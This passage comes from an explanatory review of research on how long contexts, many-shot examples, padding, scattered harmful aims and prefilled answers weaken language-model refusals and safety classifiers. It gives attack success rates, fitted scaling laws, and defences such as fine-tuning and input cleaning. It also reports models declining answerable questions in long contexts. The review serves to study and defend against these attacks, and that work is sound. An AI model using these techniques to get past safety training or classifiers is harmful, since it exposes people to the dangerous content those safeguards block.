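The average log-probability is not a failure rate. If a harmful answer has a 50% probability for one request and 0.0001% for another, the average failure rate is 25%. The average log-probability corresponds to a probability of only 0.07%, because the very unlikely answer pulls it down so far.

Results for long answers are even harder to interpret. A model can describe a fraud in many ways, so the probability of any particular description is tiny even if the model always complies. In the tests on harmful requests, the negative log-probabilities were in the hundreds. For answers this long, the trend is informative, but the values themselves are a poor guide to how often the model complies.

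Power laws also appeared in six tests unrelated to safety, including general knowledge and logical reasoning, when the researchers gave the untuned version of Claude 2.0 more examples. They take this as evidence that ordinary in-context learning also produces the harmful answers. If so, it could be hard to block the effect without damaging a useful ability.

In one simplified mathematical model, part of the network averages information from all n examples. Random differences between examples matter less as n grows, and the gap between the expected success rate and its limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n. A power law could arise this way, but its exponent for the success rate would always be 1. The exponents measured on log-probabilities varied with the size of the language model, so this account is incomplete at best.

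### What safety training changed

Anil and colleagues measured C and α at several points during ordinary safety training, both supervised and with reinforcement learning. In supervised training, the model learns to imitate good answers. Both methods raised C, so a harmful answer became less likely at the start. Neither lowered α, so additional examples continued to have about the same proportional effect. (In a figure caption, the researchers write that C fell, but their main text says that it rose, which also fits the lower probability of harm.)

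Reinforcement learning can change how sharply a model concentrates its probability on a few words, and this alone could raise C. Adjusting the setting that controls this concentration lowered C slightly, but much less than reinforcement learning had raised it.

The researchers then trained models directly against the attack. Supervised training used prompts of up to ten shots with harmful or harmless examples, always paired with a harmless final answer, and the tests used up to 30 shots. After about a billion tokens of this training, C had risen, but α had barely changed for harmful answers. Reinforcement learning on prompts of up to ten shots, with a smaller model from the Claude 2.0 family, gave a similar result. K didn't change much either.

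At first, examples of harmless answers made another harmless answer more likely. After enough supervised training, they no longer had this effect, because the model already gave such answers without them. The training could not remove the effect of examples that contradicted it.

The researchers accept that raising C may be enough to protect a model with a limited context window, since the attack can then need more examples than the window holds. But they found that combining the examples with another attack method could lower C again. In the invented case, lowering C from 16 back to 8 would cut the number of examples needed from 256 to 64.

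### Topics, model size and warnings

The examples didn't have to be about the same subject as the request. When the request concerned deception, examples drawn only from discrimination had little effect, but a mixture from every category except deception worked as well as examples about deception itself. For most other categories, removing the matching examples reduced the success rate, though it still rose as more examples were added. This suggests that the model learns a more general pattern from varied examples, such as that the assistant answers everything, than from examples on one subject.

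Larger models tended to need fewer examples. Within the Claude 2.0 family, α increased with size, so each additional example had more effect. But in an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, Anil and colleagues could fit the results on two ordinary question-answering tests using the same α for every size, changing only the level of the curve. A single α did not fit the results on psychopathy questions, so whether α depends on size seems to vary with the task. *History Anchors* also found stronger effects in larger models within some families, and Qwen 3.6 Flash, a smaller model, never switched completely to unsafe decisions.

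Adding text to the prompt can also protect the model. In one test, a warning that the question might be a trick came before the examples, and a short reminder came after the request. At 205 shots, this reduced the attack success rate from 61% to 2%. Placing 20 harmful questions with refusals in front of the examples reduced it only to 54%.

The comparison doesn't show that warnings work better than examples of refusals, because their positions also differed. The reminder was the last text before the model's reply, while 205 harmful examples separated the refusals from the request. The researchers also didn't measure whether the warning made the model refuse harmless requests. According to the main text, the test covered only deception, but according to an appendix, it covered all the categories. The appendix is probably right, because the starting rate of 61% is much closer to the average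 of the four categories at 205 shots (59%) than to the rate for deception (73%).

### A study that flattened the slope

In April 2025, Ackerman and Panickssery challenged the conclusion that training leaves α unchanged. Panickssery had also worked on the 2024 study. The pair tested two defences, separately and together, on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model.

The first defence was input cleaning. A chat service can strip a user's message of the special markers that show who is speaking, so that invented dialogues don't look exactly like real earlier turns. To simulate how an attacker might respond, the researchers replaced these markers with other labels. The second defence was fine-tuning on about 4,000 examples, a mix of normal conversations, simple number tasks, and many-shot prompts that ended in appropriate replies. Half of the many-shot prompts used the normal markers and half used substitutes.

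For the longest prompts, the table shows the percentage of replies that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged appropriate. The fine-tuning data included questions similar to those in set 1 and the insults test, but none from sets 2 and 3.

| Test | Shots | No defence | Input cleaning | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, set 1 | 48 | 56 | 99 | 98 | 98 |
| Harmful questions, set 2 | 48 | 71 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
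| Harmful questions, set 3 | 28 | 79 | 100 | 96 | 100 |
| Insults | 48 | 4 | 27 | 100 | 99 |

Input cleaning was almost enough by itself for harmful questions but not for insults. The exact figure for insults is uncertain because Claude accepted 27% of the replies, while a second judge, GPT-4 Turbo, accepted 46% of the same replies. Cleaning may work less well on stronger models. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that the small Llama model resisted partly because it did not recognise that the substitute labels marked different speakers.

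Fine-tuning changed the slope of the curve as well as its level. With substitute labels, the slope for insults went from −0.013 to 0.005, so more examples no longer made an insulting reply more likely. The slopes for sets 2 and 3 also moved from slightly below zero to slightly above it. On set 1, however, fine-tuning only flattened the slope from −0.022 to −0.013. Without substitute labels, the fine-tuned model's slope on this set was −0.011, and the researchers estimate that attacks would begin to succeed at around 256 shots. That would take about 32,000 tokens, four times the context window they used.

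Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from the 2024 results to the mixture of normal and substitute markers in their training data. Without this mixture, they write, the model failed to generalise beyond its training set. The number of shots used in training and testing may be just as important. Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten shots and tested on up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 shots for harmful questions and 65 for insults, then tested on no more than 48. Their results show that fine-tuning can flatten the slope at lengths covered in training, but not that it stays flat at longer ones.

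Training on ten shots with mixed markers and testing on 48 would help distinguish between these explanations. Ackerman and Panickssery acknowledge that the slope could steepen again in longer prompts. They think this is unlikely because the 2024 study found no change in slope up to hundreds of shots, and they suggest that training on longer attacks might solve the problem if it occurred.

The defence did little damage to ordinary in-context learning in a test where the model received up to 64 examples, each pairing a string of 16 ones and zeros with the word for odd or even, and had to work out the rule without instructions. Fine-tuned and original models performed almost identically. This partly answers the worry that blocking harmful examples would also block useful ones. But the fine-tuning data included number-sequence tasks to preserve this ability, so the result may not extend to other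 uses of examples, such as copying a writing style.

Fine-tuning also reduced needless refusals and did not significantly change scores on a general conversation test. But when Claude compared replies in normal conversations side by side, it rated the original model's reply better 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 22%. The researchers think more varied conversations in the training data would reduce this gap.

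### Examples as evidence

The power law describes how harmful answers become more likely, but not why. Several researchers have tried to explain it with Bayes' rule, a formula for updating probabilities in light of evidence. In this account, the model treats the examples as evidence about which kind of assistant it should imitate. The starting probability, called the prior, is far higher for a careful assistant than for one that answers everything. Each harmful answer in the prompt fits the second kind better, so it shifts the odds towards that kind.

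Suppose the initial odds of the harmful pattern are one to a million, and each example doubles them. After ten examples, they are about one to a thousand, and the model still refuses almost every time. After 20 they are about even, and after 30 they are about a thousand to one in favour of the harmful pattern. The model's behaviour therefore changes suddenly even though each example adds the same amount of evidence. If safety training lowers the initial odds to one to a billion, the same change comes after 30 examples instead of 20.

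In real models, later examples seem to count for less than earlier ones. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, include this with a discount δ. Their equations are

L = b + γ·n^(1−δ) and P = 1/(1 + e^(−L)).

L is the logarithm of the odds of the harmful pattern after n examples, and P is the probability that the model follows it. The constant b gives the initial odds and is negative for a behaviour that training has suppressed, while γ measures the strength of each example as evidence. The harmful pattern becomes the more probable one when L passes zero, at

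n* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−δ)).

This has the same form as the earlier equation for the number of shots. With b = −8, γ = 1 and δ = 0.5, the change comes at 64 examples. Lowering b to −16 moves it to 256, but this requires reducing the initial odds from about 1:3,000 to 1:9,000,000. In this account, safety training that raises C may simply make the harmful pattern less probable at the start.

But the two equations make different predictions about the curve as a whole, as the same invented values show.

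| Shots | Power law (C = 8, α = 0.5, K = 0) | Bayesian equation (b = −8, γ = 1, δ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 16 | 14% | 1.8% |
| 64 | 37% | 50% |
| 256 | 61% | 99.97% |

The Bayesian curve stays low for longer and then rises much further. Rates averaged over many requests may not show which equation is more accurate, because the average rises gradually even if each request changes suddenly at a different number of shots. Bigelow and colleagues note that their equation fits averages better than individual results.

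They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B with up to 128 examples of yes/no answers for five personas, including psychopathy and narcissism, and also tested two other small models. In some runs, they used activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activity to push it towards or away from a persona. As the equation predicts, steering shifted the curve along the axis showing the number of examples, much as changing the initial odds would. The correlation between predicted and observed probabilities was 0.98 on data left out of the fitting. However, those data came from different steering strengths, not longer prompts, so the result doesn't show how well the equation predicts the effect of more examples than it was fitted to.

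*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) did test this by fitting four equations, including a different Bayesian equation and the power law, to results from small models trained on artificial text. When fitted to only the first 5% of the points on each curve, the Bayesian equation predicted the rest with the smallest error, 4.9% of the average value, compared with 6.2% for the power law. When fitted to all the points, the four equations were almost equally accurate.

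On seven Gemma and Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the curves' average errors ranged from 16.0% to 16.8%, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. A logistic curve with no Bayesian derivation had the smallest error. Arora and colleagues therefore don't claim to have proved that language models follow Bayes' rule.

Their equation is useful because its constants separate the prior for a behaviour from the model's knowledge of how to carry it out. They compared the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B with the version before instruction training and found that training had lowered the prior for harmful behaviour. With enough examples, both versions still followed the harmful pattern. This may explain the results on Claude 2.0, where training made harmful answers less likely at the start but left the model just as able to learn them from examples.

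Training doesn't always work this way. In the experiments on artificial text, training on pairs of better and worse answers changed the model's knowledge of the behaviours as well as the prior, and all four equations fitted less well as it continued. Ackerman and Panickssery's flatter slopes also suggest that training can weaken the effect of the examples themselves.

Anil and colleagues placed 20 refusals before 205 harmful examples. Under the Bayesian account, if each refusal cancels one harmful answer, the model should behave roughly as if it had seen 185 examples. Interpolating between the average attack success rates at 128 and 205 shots gives a predicted fall of about three percentage points. The observed fall was seven points, which is also small. The warning's effect is harder to explain by counting examples, because a few sentences had more effect than 205 answers. Those sentences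 would have to count as much stronger evidence than any single example or greatly change the initial odds.

Adding examples also makes the prompt longer. Kim and colleagues found that attack success correlates more closely with prompt length than with the number of examples, which suggests that not all of the effect comes from what the examples show.

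## Long contexts without harmful examples

To test whether length alone affects refusals, researchers have replaced the harmful examples with harmless text, such as novels, encyclopedia articles, random tokens, or ordinary questions and answers. If refusals still change, harmful examples can't be the cause. But a very long input can make a model worse at tasks in general, including harmful ones, so researchers need to measure its ability as well as its refusals.

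### Agents with up to 200,000 tokens of padding

Hadeliya and colleagues tested agents, language models that carry out multi-step tasks by calling software tools. The tasks came from AgentHarm, a public benchmark with harmful tasks in eight categories, such as fraud and disinformation, and harmless tasks for comparison. The tools only simulate real services, so no agent posted or sent anything. The researchers used the easiest version of each task, which gives step-by-step instructions and names the first tool to call, so any later failure would be more likely to come from the padding than from the task's difficulty.

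A language model judged whether each agent had refused. The researchers also used a fixed checklist to score harm from 0 to 1, based on how much of the harmful task the agent completed. The table shows the results as they added random tokens after the task, up to 200,000 for GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast and up to 150,000 for GPT-5.

| Model | Context window (tokens) | Refusals of harmful tasks | Score on harmless tasks |
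|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million | Rose from about 5% to about 40% | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | Fell from about 80% to between 10% and 40% | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | Dipped slightly, then jumped near the limit of the window | Fell by 10 points |
| GPT-5 | 400,000 | Stayed very high | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, the longest padding tried |

The range for Grok 4 Fast comes from two inconsistent figures in the paper. The abstract gives a refusal rate of about 10% with 200,000 tokens of padding, but the results section gives half the starting rate, which would be about 40%. Either way the fall is large, but its exact size is uncertain.

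The size of a model's context window poorly predicted the length at which problems would start. Grok 4 Fast's scores collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, at most a twentieth of the length it officially accepts. Some of the differences between models may come from the online services the researchers used to access them, since these varied and may add their own safety filters.

The type of padding also mattered. GPT-4.1-nano's harm scores were highest with unrelated fiction, followed by encyclopedia articles, random tokens and descriptions of other tasks. The researchers compared the four types at the same lengths, so length can't explain this order. The descriptions of other tasks weren't neutral padding, since they included harmful tasks and an instruction to ignore them. Encyclopedia articles about disinformation could also make a model more cautious before a disinformation task,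 a risk the researchers considered when they chose the articles.

A few refusals came after the agent had already called at least one tool. Hadeliya and colleagues call these delayed refusals and found that longer contexts increased their share of all refusals, especially for Grok 4 Fast. An agent that searches for a victim's details and then declines to write the message counts as having refused, although it has done part of the task.

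### Refusals and lost ability

An agent can get a low harm score because it refuses or because it tries and fails. Write r for the refusal rate and c for the average score on the tasks that the agent attempts. The harm score is then roughly

H = (1 − r) × c.

The formula is approximate because an agent that refuses partway keeps credit for the steps it completed. The score on harmless tasks estimates c, provided the agent seldom refuses those tasks. For GPT-4.1-nano, the formula gives 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76 without padding and 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24 with 200,000 tokens. This threefold fall matches what Hadeliya and colleagues measured.

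The harm score would have fallen to 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48 if only the refusals had changed, and to 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38 if only the ability had changed. By this estimate, GPT-4.1-nano looked safer mainly because it had become less capable. A developer who improved its handling of long inputs could therefore make it more dangerous without changing its safety training.

For Grok 4 Fast, the harm score at 200,000 tokens would be near zero whatever the refusal rate, because c is zero. Its agents refused less often but still accomplished nothing. A low refusal rate can go with little harm in other settings too. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), GPT-6 Luna explicitly refused 46.0% of harmful requests and fulfilled 2.7%. When it ran inside a scientific agent called DrugAgent, it explicitly refused only 8.7%, but it also fulfilled fewer, at 1.3%.

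A rising refusal rate is just as ambiguous, because a model may refuse a task it can no longer interpret. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something similar happened to GPT-4.1-nano. Its refusal rate was lower at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000, while its ability continued to decline, and it scored about the same on harmful and harmless tasks. If safety training caused the extra refusals, they should occur mostly on harmful tasks. Comparing refusal rates for both kinds of task at every length would show whether they do.

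Models also decline to answer more often in long contexts that contain nothing harmful. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, an unreviewed preprint, Eliav (2026) filled the context with facts about invented solar systems, guilds and creatures, then asked questions, some of which contained a false premise. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 0% of the false-premise questions with 2,000 tokens of context, 70% with 64,000 and 90% with 128,000. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rate rose from 15% with 2,000 tokens to 79% with 512,000.

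Poor recall doesn't fully explain these refusals. Up to 64,000 tokens, all five models answered nearly all the plain factual questions correctly, yet Haiku was already declining most of the questions with false premises. Saying that the text doesn't contain enough information is a fairly sensible reply to such a question. But a study of harmful requests that counted every such reply as a safety refusal would overestimate how cautious the model had become.

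### Harmless filler after a hostile instruction

Kim and colleagues tested chat models rather than agents, so their results depend less on a model's ability to complete a long task. They chose 50 harmful requests that models refused when the only accompanying text was a safe instruction. They filled contexts of up to 128,000 tokens with harmful questions and answers, harmless questions and answers, a mixture of both, continuous prose or meaningless text. The main tests used Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models, and GPT-4o judged the replies.

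Kim and colleagues found that filling the context with harmless questions and answers led to about as many successful attacks as filling it with harmful ones, and to more in the Llama models. Continuous prose led to even more successful attacks on the Llama 3.1 models and the largest Qwen model. Even meaningless text could weaken refusals. If harmful examples work by teaching a model to give harmful answers, text without such examples should not have weakened refusals. Kim and colleagues conclude that context length matters most.

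In the comparisons of fillers, every prompt began with a hostile instruction that pushed the model towards unsafe answers. The comparisons therefore show that the content of the filler makes little difference once such an instruction is present, but not that a model will answer a harmful question just because it follows a long novel. When the researchers used a safe instruction instead, the models mostly resisted, and attacks became more successful mainly near the 128,000-token limit.

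The rise near the limit under the safe instruction is the paper's best evidence that length alone has an effect. The size of the effect is hard to judge because the researchers kept only requests that models had refused once. Some of these would probably succeed on a second try without filler. A control that retried each request several times without filler would test this.

### Why the results don't follow a power law

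Anil and colleagues found that each added example made Claude 2.0 more likely to give a harmful answer, following a smooth power law. Kim and colleagues found a pattern that a power law cannot describe, because a power law either always rises or always falls. Under a hostile instruction, attack success typically reached an early peak at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell as the context grew, and rose again near the maximum length.

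The claim that length matters more than the number of examples doesn't itself conflict with the earlier results. Anil and colleagues' examples averaged about 340 tokens, so n examples had a total length of about L = 340n. Substituting n = L/340 gives

C·n^(−α) = C·340^α·L^(−α).

A power law in the number of examples is therefore also a power law in length, with the same exponent, so their main curves can't show which of the two matters. Their tests with different subjects suggest that content matters rather than length, because examples about discrimination alone also lengthened the prompt but had little effect on requests about deception. Kim and colleagues found no consistent advantage for any subject or for a mixture of subjects.

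Differences in measurement may explain part of the conflict over the shape of the curve. Anil and colleagues fitted their power law to the probability of a harmful answer written in advance, whereas Kim and colleagues counted replies that fulfilled the request. A long context could make a model more likely to begin a harmful answer but also more likely to leave it muddled or incomplete, so that fewer replies count as fulfilling the request. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Claude 2.0's rate of harmful replies also rose steadily once there were more than a few examples.

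The hostile instruction probably accounts for the early peak. In the set of 512 examples, each example averages 256 tokens, so the peak comes after only two to four of them. Without such an instruction, Claude 2.0 almost never gave harmful replies after so few examples. A context of 1,000 tokens is also too short to show much about long inputs. The hostile instruction could also explain the later fall, if its influence from the front of the context weakened as the filler grew.

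The models and the examples differed as well. Anil and colleagues generated new examples with a model that had no safety training, while Kim and colleagues used public datasets. Kim and colleagues suggest that harmful content may need to be new to a model to have its full effect. Developers may have used well-known public questions in safety training, which could have taught Llama models to refuse them. The earlier tests on harmful requests also stopped at about 70,000 tokens, so they did not cover the range of the final rise, near 128,000. Testing one model with both sets of examples, each with and without the hostile instruction, would separate most of these explanations.

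### Length and dilution

Padding a request with other text lengthens the input and reduces the request's share of it. A 20-token request makes up a fifth of a 100-token input but only 0.02% of a 100,000-token one. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) separated the two effects for 15 safety classifiers, the models that services use to screen messages and replies. They surrounded an unsafe text with encyclopedia articles in one test, and in the other repeated the unsafe text until it filled the same length.

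As inputs grew from 256 to about 32,000 words, the share of unsafe texts that the classifiers caught fell from 76% to 25% when articles surrounded the unsafe text, but only from 85% to 68% when the unsafe text was repeated instead. Length without dilution therefore lowered detection by about 18 points, compared with 51 when both changed, which leaves 33 points attributable to dilution. This comparison may understate the effect of length, because repetition also gives a classifier many chances to detect the same unsafe text.

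Dilution may also weaken refusals in chat models, but it can't explain all the results on agents. If it were the main influence, more padding should lower every model's refusal rate, but GPT-4.1-nano's rose. The finding is more directly useful as a warning about judges, a problem Hadeliya and colleagues avoided by having their judges ignore the padding.

Salmani and Lewis used Llama Guard 4 as the classifier for their 51-turn conversations. In Chen and colleagues' tests, it caught 56% of unsafe texts at 256 words but only 7% at about 32,000 words. If it also missed more unsafe replies late in a conversation, the true fall in safety would be steeper than Salmani and Lewis reported. The comparison is loose because Salmani and Lewis's conversations pursued a harmful aim throughout, so they contained much less neutral text than Chen and colleagues' tests.

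### The position of the request

*Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (Shah, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that models complied with a harmful request more often when it came before a long harmless text than when it came after.

Agents seem to give the opposite result. For both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast, Hadeliya and colleagues found that harm scores dropped more slowly when the padding came before the task than when it came after. But harm scores also depend on ability. An agent has to return to its instructions at every step, and padding after the task may put them 100,000 tokens back, whereas a chat model needs to find the request only once. Padding after the task, which makes a chat model less likely to refuse, may therefore make an agent less able to finish, and the harm score would mostly reflect that loss of ability.

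*Constitutional adapters* (2026) placed a safety instruction at the start of the input and inserted text from old books between it and a known attack prompt. The instruction protected the model less as the inserted text grew longer, and in some cases the model did worse with the instruction than without it at the same length. Protection held up much better when the researchers instead adjusted the model's internal activity at every token, so that protection no longer depended on a distant instruction.

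Distance from the request may also help explain why warnings with a reminder right after the request protected Claude 2.0 better than refusals at the start of the prompt. An operator who puts all safety instructions at the top of a system prompt may get less protection from them in a long session than in a short test.

### Ordinary tasks before a harmful one

Long histories can also make models safer. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) had seven open-weight models complete up to 20 ordinary tasks, such as listing files or checking an account balance, before giving them a harmful one. Each model faced the same 400 harmful tasks after different numbers of ordinary ones. Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether the agent had done or tried to do anything harmful.

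All seven models were safer after 20 tasks than at the start. The safe-response rate rose from 6% to 58% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 44% to 73% for Qwen3-4B and from 83% to 92% for Gemma-4-26B. On AgentHarm, the benchmark that Hadeliya and colleagues padded with unrelated text, the average gain was 23 points.

Adding 20 earlier tasks changed the agents' scores on two tests of ordinary tool use by between −4 and +8 points, so the agents had not simply lost the ability to do harm. Another version of the experiment failed this check. When Sun and colleagues kept the earlier requests and replaced the agents' replies with random text, safety often improved even more, but Llama-3.1-8B's score on one of the tool tests fell from 82% to 53%.

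Length probably did not cause the improvement. Llama-3.1-8B gained 33 of its 52 points after a single ordinary task. When random text replaced both the requests and the replies, Qwen3-30B became slightly less safe, although Qwen3.5-9B still improved by 24 points. In most models the earlier requests seemed to matter more than the replies. Sun and colleagues hypothesize that a run of ordinary tasks puts the model into the role of a careful agent.

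It is less clear whether an agent's own earlier work on a harmful task has the same effect. *CyberDualEval* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Terra on 50 computer security tasks, each divided into phases. The model refused 44 times when every phase began with an empty context and 41 times when the context carried over. With a single run of 50 tasks, a difference of three could easily be due to chance.

### Harmful aims that the model has to infer

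In all these experiments, the harmful request appears explicitly somewhere in the input. Fu and colleagues instead studied aims that a model has to infer from scattered information, so in their tests the history is part of the request.

The researchers took 100 harmful requests from a public dataset and prepared four versions of each. One version stated the request outright in the context. In the others, the model had to combine two, three or four pieces to work out the aim. They scattered the pieces at random through text from books, in contexts of 16,000 or 64,000 tokens, and also presented them with no added text. Every version ended with the same neutral question.

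The table gives attack success rates, which count only replies that received the judge's top score. The rates for inferred aims are averages over the three versions in which the model had to combine pieces.

| Model | Stated, 64,000 tokens (%) | Inferred, no padding (%) | Inferred, 64,000 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 15 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 25 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 19 | 48 |
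| GPT-oss-120b | 2 | 9 | 60 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0 | 56 | 40 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45 | 73 | 94 |
| Average of all 15 models | 5 | 45 | 58 |

Hiding the aim of a request raised the attack success rate much more than lengthening the context did. Without padding, the average success rate was 0% when the aim was stated and 45% when it had to be inferred. Padding to 64,000 tokens added 13 percentage points for inferred aims and 5 for stated ones, and nearly all of that increase appeared by 16,000 tokens. In three of the 15 models, attacks with inferred aims were no more successful at 64,000 tokens than without padding.

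The 45-point gap without padding may also arise because the pieces contain parts of the answer, whereas the stated version contains only the request. A model given the pieces can carry out the inferred aim largely by repeating what it has just read, but a model given only the request must supply the harmful information itself. Adding the stated request to the same pieces would show how much of the gap comes from hiding the aim. The pieces are also not all harmless. Another model checked all 300 sets and found that 161 contained at least one piece with some sign of harm.

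A model that can't work out the aim can't carry it out, so failures to infer the aim lower the success rate. The average increase with length therefore can't come from models losing track of the pieces. But Qwen3-Next-80B may have missed some pieces in the longer text, which could explain why its success rate fell from 56% to 40%.

To test whether models could infer a scattered aim, Fu and colleagues divided and scattered harmless aims in the same way. GPT-oss-20b inferred 95–100% of them at every length. With harmful aims, the attack success rate against it rose from 11% without padding to 52% at 64,000 tokens. The model could evidently still combine the pieces but became less likely to refuse to act on the result. Two other models showed a similar pattern. The position of the pieces in the text made little difference.

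The harmless control also casts some doubt on the good results for stated requests. When the context stated a harmless aim outright, GPT-oss-20b's accuracy fell from 95% without padding to 75% at 64,000 tokens. At that length, the model may have overlooked some of the stated harmful requests that it didn't fulfil.

Letting a model reason longer before answering reduced the failures. For GPT-oss-120b at 64,000 tokens, the attack success rate fell from 88% with low reasoning effort to 60% with medium and 37% with high. If the extra reasoning had only helped the model combine the pieces, attacks should have become more successful.

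Judging by its reasoning text, GPT-oss-20b combined the pieces without recognising the harm in 73% of cases at 16,000 tokens and low effort. In another 20%, it complied but added a warning. At high effort, these shares fell to 13% and 10%. The analysis is observational, so better recognition of harm may not be the only reason that attacks failed more often at high effort. But much of the problem seems to be that the model did not check whether the aim it had worked out was harmful.

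## Answers already begun for the model

With a prefill, someone else writes the start of the model's answer, which may be one word or hundreds, and the model continues from there. In the tests described so far, the model wrote its answer from the first word, whatever came before the request.

### What a started answer changes

Each token depends on all those before it, and the model treats a prefill like words it has just written, because nothing in the sequence records who wrote them. For a prefill of k tokens, the probability of the rest of the answer is

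P(y_{k+1}, …, y_T | x, y₁, …, y_k) = P(y_{k+1} | x, y₁, …, y_k) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1}).

When the first k tokens of an answer are prefilled, the probability that the model completes it is the product of the probabilities of the remaining tokens, each given the text before it. If safety training made a harmful answer unlikely mainly by lowering the probabilities of those first k tokens, a prefill removes most of the protection.

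Suppose that, before safety training, a model begins to answer the sedative question 50% of the time and goes on to give a dose in 90% of those replies, so it gives a dose 45% of the time overall. Safety training cuts the 50% to 0.1% but leaves the 90% unchanged, so the overall rate falls to 0.09%. A tester who sends only the question will find the model almost perfectly safe. If the tester also supplies the opening of an answer, the model will give a dose 90% of the time, the same rate as before safety training.

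Like a prefill, invented replies in earlier turns, such as those in many-shot prompts, are text that the model never wrote. But the software closes each of those turns and, after the request, adds the marker that opens a new reply. The model then chooses the first token itself, at the point where its training taught it to refuse. A prefill supplies the first tokens, so the model starts writing after that point.

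### Who can write in the model's voice

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can write a prefill, but when a model runs on a company's servers, the company decides whether users can. Anthropic still promoted the feature in 2025, in *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*.

Anthropic began withdrawing prefills with Claude Opus 4.6, which launched without them on 5 February 2026, according to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released on 9 June, return an error when a request contains a prefill. Fable 5.1 also rejects prefills, and Anthropic tells developers in *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* to use instructions in the system prompt instead. Prefills that worked on Claude Haiku 4.5 can cause errors on Haiku 5.5, released on 7 October.

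The entries for these releases give no reason for withdrawing prefills, so it may not have been a safety measure. Fable models always have the option of reasoning before they answer, which may be hard to combine with a prefill. But that may not explain why Opus 4.6 lost prefills too, since its entry only recommends that mode of reasoning.

The restriction applies only to the answer in progress. A Databricks customer ran into it with Claude Opus 4.7. In *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*, cormierjohn quotes the error message that the conversation "must end with a user message". A conversation that ends this way can still contain earlier assistant replies that a developer invented.

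Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes a partial limit on changing the conversation history. When a developer sends the model's earlier reasoning back to it, the service checks whether anything before that reasoning has changed. On accounts created since 31 August 2026, a change causes an error by default. The check applies only when earlier reasoning is sent back, so it doesn't seem to stop anyone from inventing a history that contains none.

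### Safety training and the opening of an answer

Researchers most often explain the effect of prefills with an account from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They call safety alignment shallow when training changes mainly the first few tokens of a model's output. They studied Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, each in a chat version with safety training and a base version without it. They used GPT-4 to judge the models' answers to 330 harmful requests.

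The chat models' refusals hardly varied in their opening words. Llama began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its replies, and Gemma began with "I am unable" in 96.7%. The researchers then started the base models' answers with refusal openings and let the models continue. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers.

| Base model | No prefill | "I apologize" | "I apologize, but I cannot" |
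|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 68.6 | 14.4 | 2.1 |
| Gemma-7B | 85.4 | 14.1 | 1.0 |

Without any prefill, the chat versions gave harmful answers to 0% and 2.1% of the requests. The five-word prefill therefore made the base models look about as safe as models with safety training. The base models had presumably learned from ordinary text that a refusal isn't usually followed by what was refused. "I apologize" alone worked less well, perhaps because an apology can introduce an answer as well as a refusal.

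The result shows that a model could pass a safety test even if training had taught it only how to begin its answers. It doesn't show that real training works this way, so Qi and colleagues also compared the chat and base models at each position in an answer.

### KL divergence by token position

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. At position k of an answer y, the comparison is

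D_k = Σ_v P_chat(v | x, y₁, …, y_{k−1}) × ln[P_chat(v | x, y₁, …, y_{k−1}) / P_base(v | x, y₁, …, y_{k−1})],

where the sum covers every token v that could come next. D_k is zero if the two models give every token the same probability, and it grows as their predictions move apart.

As an invented example, suppose only two tokens are possible at each position, one that refuses and one that continues a harmful answer. At position 1, the base model gives the refusal 20% and the chat model gives it 95%. The divergence is

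0.95 × ln(0.95/0.20) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.80) ≈ 1.34.

At position 6, both models have read the same five tokens of a harmful answer.

| Position | Refusal, base model | Refusal, chat model | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 95% | 1.34 |
| 6 | 5% | 10% | 0.02 |

Safety training doubled the chance of a refusal at position 6, but the chat model still continues the harmful answer nine times out of ten.

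Qi and colleagues took harmful answers from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo whose safeguards had been removed, and ran them through both versions of each model. For both Llama and Gemma, the two versions' next-token predictions diverged far more over the first few tokens than later. Part of this pattern may be unrelated to safety. Grammar and subject matter leave fewer choices for the next word in the middle of a sentence, so any two models would tend to make more similar predictions there.

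Training on harmful examples provides stronger evidence because it is an intervention. Training the Llama chat model on 100 harmful examples in the usual way raised its attack success rate from 1.5% to 88.9% and changed its output most at the first few tokens. When the training was repeated with a strong penalty for changing the first five tokens and a weak one for later tokens, the rate rose to only 4.6%.

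Qi and colleagues suggest that ordinary safety training has this effect because it gives the model little chance to learn how to recover from a harmful opening. People who write example answers for supervised training don't normally begin a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own replies, and once almost all of these begin with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening.

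### Training a model to stop partway

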